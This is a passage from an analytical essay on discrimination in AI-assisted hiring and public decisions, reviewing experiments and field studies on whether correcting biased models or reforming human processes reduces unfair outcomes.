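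3. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

The discriminatory models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These were the patterns in their choices:

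| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Discriminatory model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The warning did not protect applicants, since professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. But they followed neither closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

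The experiment supports part of each side's case. Correcting the model changed the professionals' decisions about men and women, which counts against the claim that technical fixes are ineffective. But the same correction did not remove the preference for Germans, which a test of the model alone would not have predicted. The researchers had also feared that prejudiced people might use a fair model's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, as the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with none.

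The fair models are a limited test of fairness corrections. The researchers first tried a standard toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they deleted both columns. As Kamiran and Calders found with the census data, other columns can supply the information in a deleted one. The labels also came from measured performance rather than earlier human decisions, so the experiment is about how people use a model, not about biased records.

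In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave reasons that mostly had to do with their organisations. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), therefore recommends going beyond human checks.

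### Choosing between equal candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 participants in the final analysis were American adults from an online panel, not professional recruiters. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two candidates were white, two were either Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one was plainly unqualified. The researchers matched the other four for quality. Three places cannot be split evenly between two pairs, so a participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group.

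The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In the moderate conditions, the bias matched what they had measured in real language models, or its mirror image. In the severe conditions, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Advice | AI favours white candidates | People favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
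| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

People copied moderate AI bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Those who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted substantially towards non-white candidates when the AI severely favoured those candidates.

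The design probably explains much of the contrast with the Commission's experiment. Wilson and colleagues made the qualified candidates equally good, so the recommendation was the main difference between them, and participants lost nothing by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had money at stake. Employers often have several good candidates for a post, so advice that settles the choice between them could still do a lot of harm. But the 90 per cent figure doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else.

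The table also offers some support for technical correction. People given neutral advice chose white and non-white candidates about equally often, so replacing a biased model with a neutral one would have removed the disparity. However, this would have done no better than removing the AI.

### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, the recruiters searched a database of over 180,000 CVs and contacted suitable people. From 2023, an algorithm also gave them a list of 100 candidates at the start, which they could examine or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

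| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top candidates, as if recruiters had contacted them all) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the algorithm's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |

The recruiters reduced the algorithm's bias instead of copying it. Their choices became more equal as they took more care. When they skipped the list, the ratio rose from 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens to 0.813 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm together produced the fairest lists.

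The evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm is stronger than the evidence that the algorithm improved the recruiters. Nobody assigned vacancies at random, and recruiters often decided whether to look at the list based on the industry or the difficulty of the job. The algorithm's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted. The advantage of looking at the list was only 0.04, so much of it may come from the kind of job.

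The ratio also counts everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the vacancy. If most vacancies were for electricians, the ratio would be low even if every recruiter were fair. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each job category, men were over-represented among the people contacted in about 85 per cent of categories, so the mix of vacancies is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

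The Jobindex algorithm was trained on candidates' responses to recruiters' earlier messages. Until September 2021 recruiters saw names and photographs, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm picked up a bias from that period. If so, it preserved prejudices that are harder for recruiters to act on now that they no longer see those details. People can also undo a correction. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study in which an algorithm's gender-balanced shortlists reduced bias in some occupations, but not in those where the people choosing had strong preferences.

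### What institutions can do

Selbst and colleagues recommend considering the traps in reverse order. A developer would first ask whether the problem needs technology, then how a tool would change people's behaviour, what fairness means to those affected, whether the method's assumptions fit the setting, and whether the design accounts for the people who use it. Selbst and colleagues did not test this process. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, collected 100 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that offer remedies for bias in AI, including design principles and changes to how organisations work. They conclude that technical solutions are essential but need human oversight and ethical frameworks. The review is a useful catalogue, but papers qualified by proposing a remedy, so the number of papers is not evidence that the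 remedies work.

Auditing human decisions first does not reduce bias by itself, but it can prevent a correction in the wrong direction. Amsterdam's check of its caseworkers found that they were biased in the opposite direction from the model trained on their investigations. An institution that checked only the model could easily assume that its staff shared the model's bias. Audits also help institutions choose a method, because a panel that refuses women at random needs a different correction from one that refuses women with career gaps.

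**Structured criteria.** The rubric for master's admissions kept much of the injected bias out of a model. The experiment did not test whether admissions officers judge more fairly with a rubric than without one, so it supports structured human judgement only indirectly.

Institutions can also limit what their staff see, as Jobindex did when it hid names, photographs and ages. Kaya and Bogers's data begin after that change, so they cannot show how much it helped, but the recruiters' ratio of 0.813 suggests that it did not bring parity. Hiding information can even increase racial discrimination. Green and Chen cite research that found this effect from American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. The laws were meant to help Black applicants, but employers guessed who had a record and overestimated how many Black applicants did.

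**Several independent raters.** More raters reduce random errors, but not a prejudice they share. Suppose each member of a panel has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a qualified woman, independently of the others. A majority vote of three reduces the chance to

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

Now suppose that each member has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a qualified woman with a career gap. By the same calculation, the panel has a 90 per cent chance of refusing her, so the vote makes the effect of the prejudice worse. Out of 25 such women, a single rater would wrongly refuse 20 on average, and the panel between 22 and 23. Extra raters help against this kind of bias only if some of them do not share it.

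Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some workplace bias training uses similar tests. Taking it first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by up to 13 per cent. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for guidance and feedback, but only after it had ended, so it did not test these proposals.

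**Involving the people affected.** Selbst and colleagues suggest working with advocacy groups, social scientists or the affected people themselves, who otherwise have little say in what counts as a solution. Kaya and Bogers based their fairness measure partly on interviews with job seekers, recruiters and companies. In Amsterdam, the developers dropped age from the model after benefit recipients objected to the project. Neither case shows whether consultation made decisions less biased.

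**Appeals.** For the courts, Selbst and colleagues suggest combining a model that people can understand with a formal chance for defence lawyers to challenge its results. None of the experiments above included an appeal, but its effect would depend on how many people appealed and how often they succeeded. If half of the 20 wrongly refused women appealed and the school upheld 80 per cent of their appeals, it would correct 8 decisions. The other 12 would stand, 10 of them because the applicant never appealed. Appeals could also supply some of the deserved labels that ordinary records lack, but only for people with the confidence and time to appeal, which is another form of selection bias.

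Amsterdam's pilot is the clearest case for monitoring fairness after launch, because it exposed gaps that the earlier test had missed. In the Jobindex data, the ratio rose significantly over the 27 months when recruiters looked at the algorithm's list, although nobody retrained the algorithm. Kaya and Bogers can only guess that recruiters learned to compensate for its weaknesses. A process can evidently become more or less fair while its software stays the same, so a test at launch soon goes out of date.

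**Deciding not to build.** Selbst and colleagues want researchers to compare a proposed model with the existing human process and with policies that would make the model unnecessary. For example, a court could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime instead of scoring every defendant. The comparison matters because a model may change little. Kentucky's tool had little lasting effect on how many defendants judges released. But an institution that rejects a model keeps its current staff and their prejudices. In the Commission's experiment, professionals who received no advice favoured women and Germans.

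### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

The sociotechnical proposal requires institutions to study and change what their staff do, both of which are hard. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because they make it easier to examine the entire decision process. Using algorithms also forces an institution to specify what it wants and what it will trade away to get it.

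This is a strong argument. An auditor can test a model on thousands of paired applications, as Gao and colleagues did, whereas a human selector would notice the pattern and might sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. The St George's case also supports the argument, although it is usually told as a warning about computers. Once Franglen had turned the selectors' habits into rules, the Commission for Racial Equality could measure their prejudice.

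Software is also easier to change. A developer can replace a model overnight, and the new one will apply to every later case, whereas each member of staff has to be trained, and so does anyone who replaces them. None of the human remedies above was shown to produce an improvement as large as the one Obermeyer's team achieved by changing what a health model predicted.

Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that the benefits are not automatic and depend on suitable legal requirements. Outsiders could examine Amsterdam's model because the city opened its files, but nobody outside Amazon has the data to determine why its hiring tool marked women down. Even with full access to a model, an auditor can learn what it does but cannot learn from that what it should have done.

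Correcting a model may also change its advice without changing the decisions, depending on how closely staff follow that advice. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people followed it so closely that correcting the model would have been enough, but in Kentucky even a perfect correction would have had little effect.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because software can also help expose human bias. Kaya and Bogers could compare recruiters with the algorithm only because the platform had logged which CVs each recruiter saw, opened and chose. An institution that records both the model's advice and the final decision can measure whether its staff overrule the model more often for women than for men.

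### Can anyone test the claim?

Another objection is that "sociotechnical" can mean almost anything. A defender of the idea can blame a corrected model's failure on some part of the setting that the developers left out, and attribute its success to a setting that happened to suit it. Dolata and colleagues invite this criticism when they write that a solution has worked only if the whole system reaches "a state of coherence" in which it generates fewer biases, but do not say how to measure coherence. They also say that an auditor would have to check a system's output against all possible biases, which nobody can do. Vague duties may also suit companies, because they can consult widely and publish their principles without changing any decisions.

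Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model a whole society, and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical one, such as the judge who reads a model's score. Researchers should then state which parts of the system their test covered. Under that rule, a developer who had tested only the model could say that its recommendations satisfied parity, but not that the hiring process was fair.

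This narrower version is testable. Researchers can randomly give staff a corrected model, an uncorrected one or none, and compare the gap between groups in final decisions with the gap in the model's advice. If the two gaps always matched, testing the model would be enough and the sociotechnical claim would add little. They nearly matched in Wilson and colleagues' moderate conditions, but not for nationality in the Commission's experiment, where the professionals kept favouring Germans after the model had stopped doing so. An institution can't tell in advance which pattern its staff will follow, so it has to run the test.

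### Decisions will not wait

Reforming an institution takes years, during which it keeps making decisions. If a school wrongly refuses 20 women a year, 60 women will lose their places during a three-year review. Correcting the model might help some of them at the next admissions round, and refusing to use an imperfect remedy also harms people. Amsterdam illustrates the danger, because it stopped its model but kept postponing its report on human bias in the same process.

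Selbst and colleagues would reply that a quick fix can delay reform by making the problem look solved. They call this *rhetorical closure*, a term from the history of technology for when people declare a problem solved and move on, whether or not it is. Suppose the school reweighs its records and the acceptance rates become equal. If the panel had refused women with career gaps, the model could still refuse them, while the equal rates made it seem fair.

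Some institutional changes are quick, so an institution does not always have to choose between a correction now and a reform in several years. Jobindex could hide names and photographs by changing its search page. A school could give its selectors pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name or a career gap, and learn within one admissions round whether the name or the gap changed the result. It would then know whether re-weighting was likely to help the women it had been refusing, and could use the correction while it worked on slower reforms.
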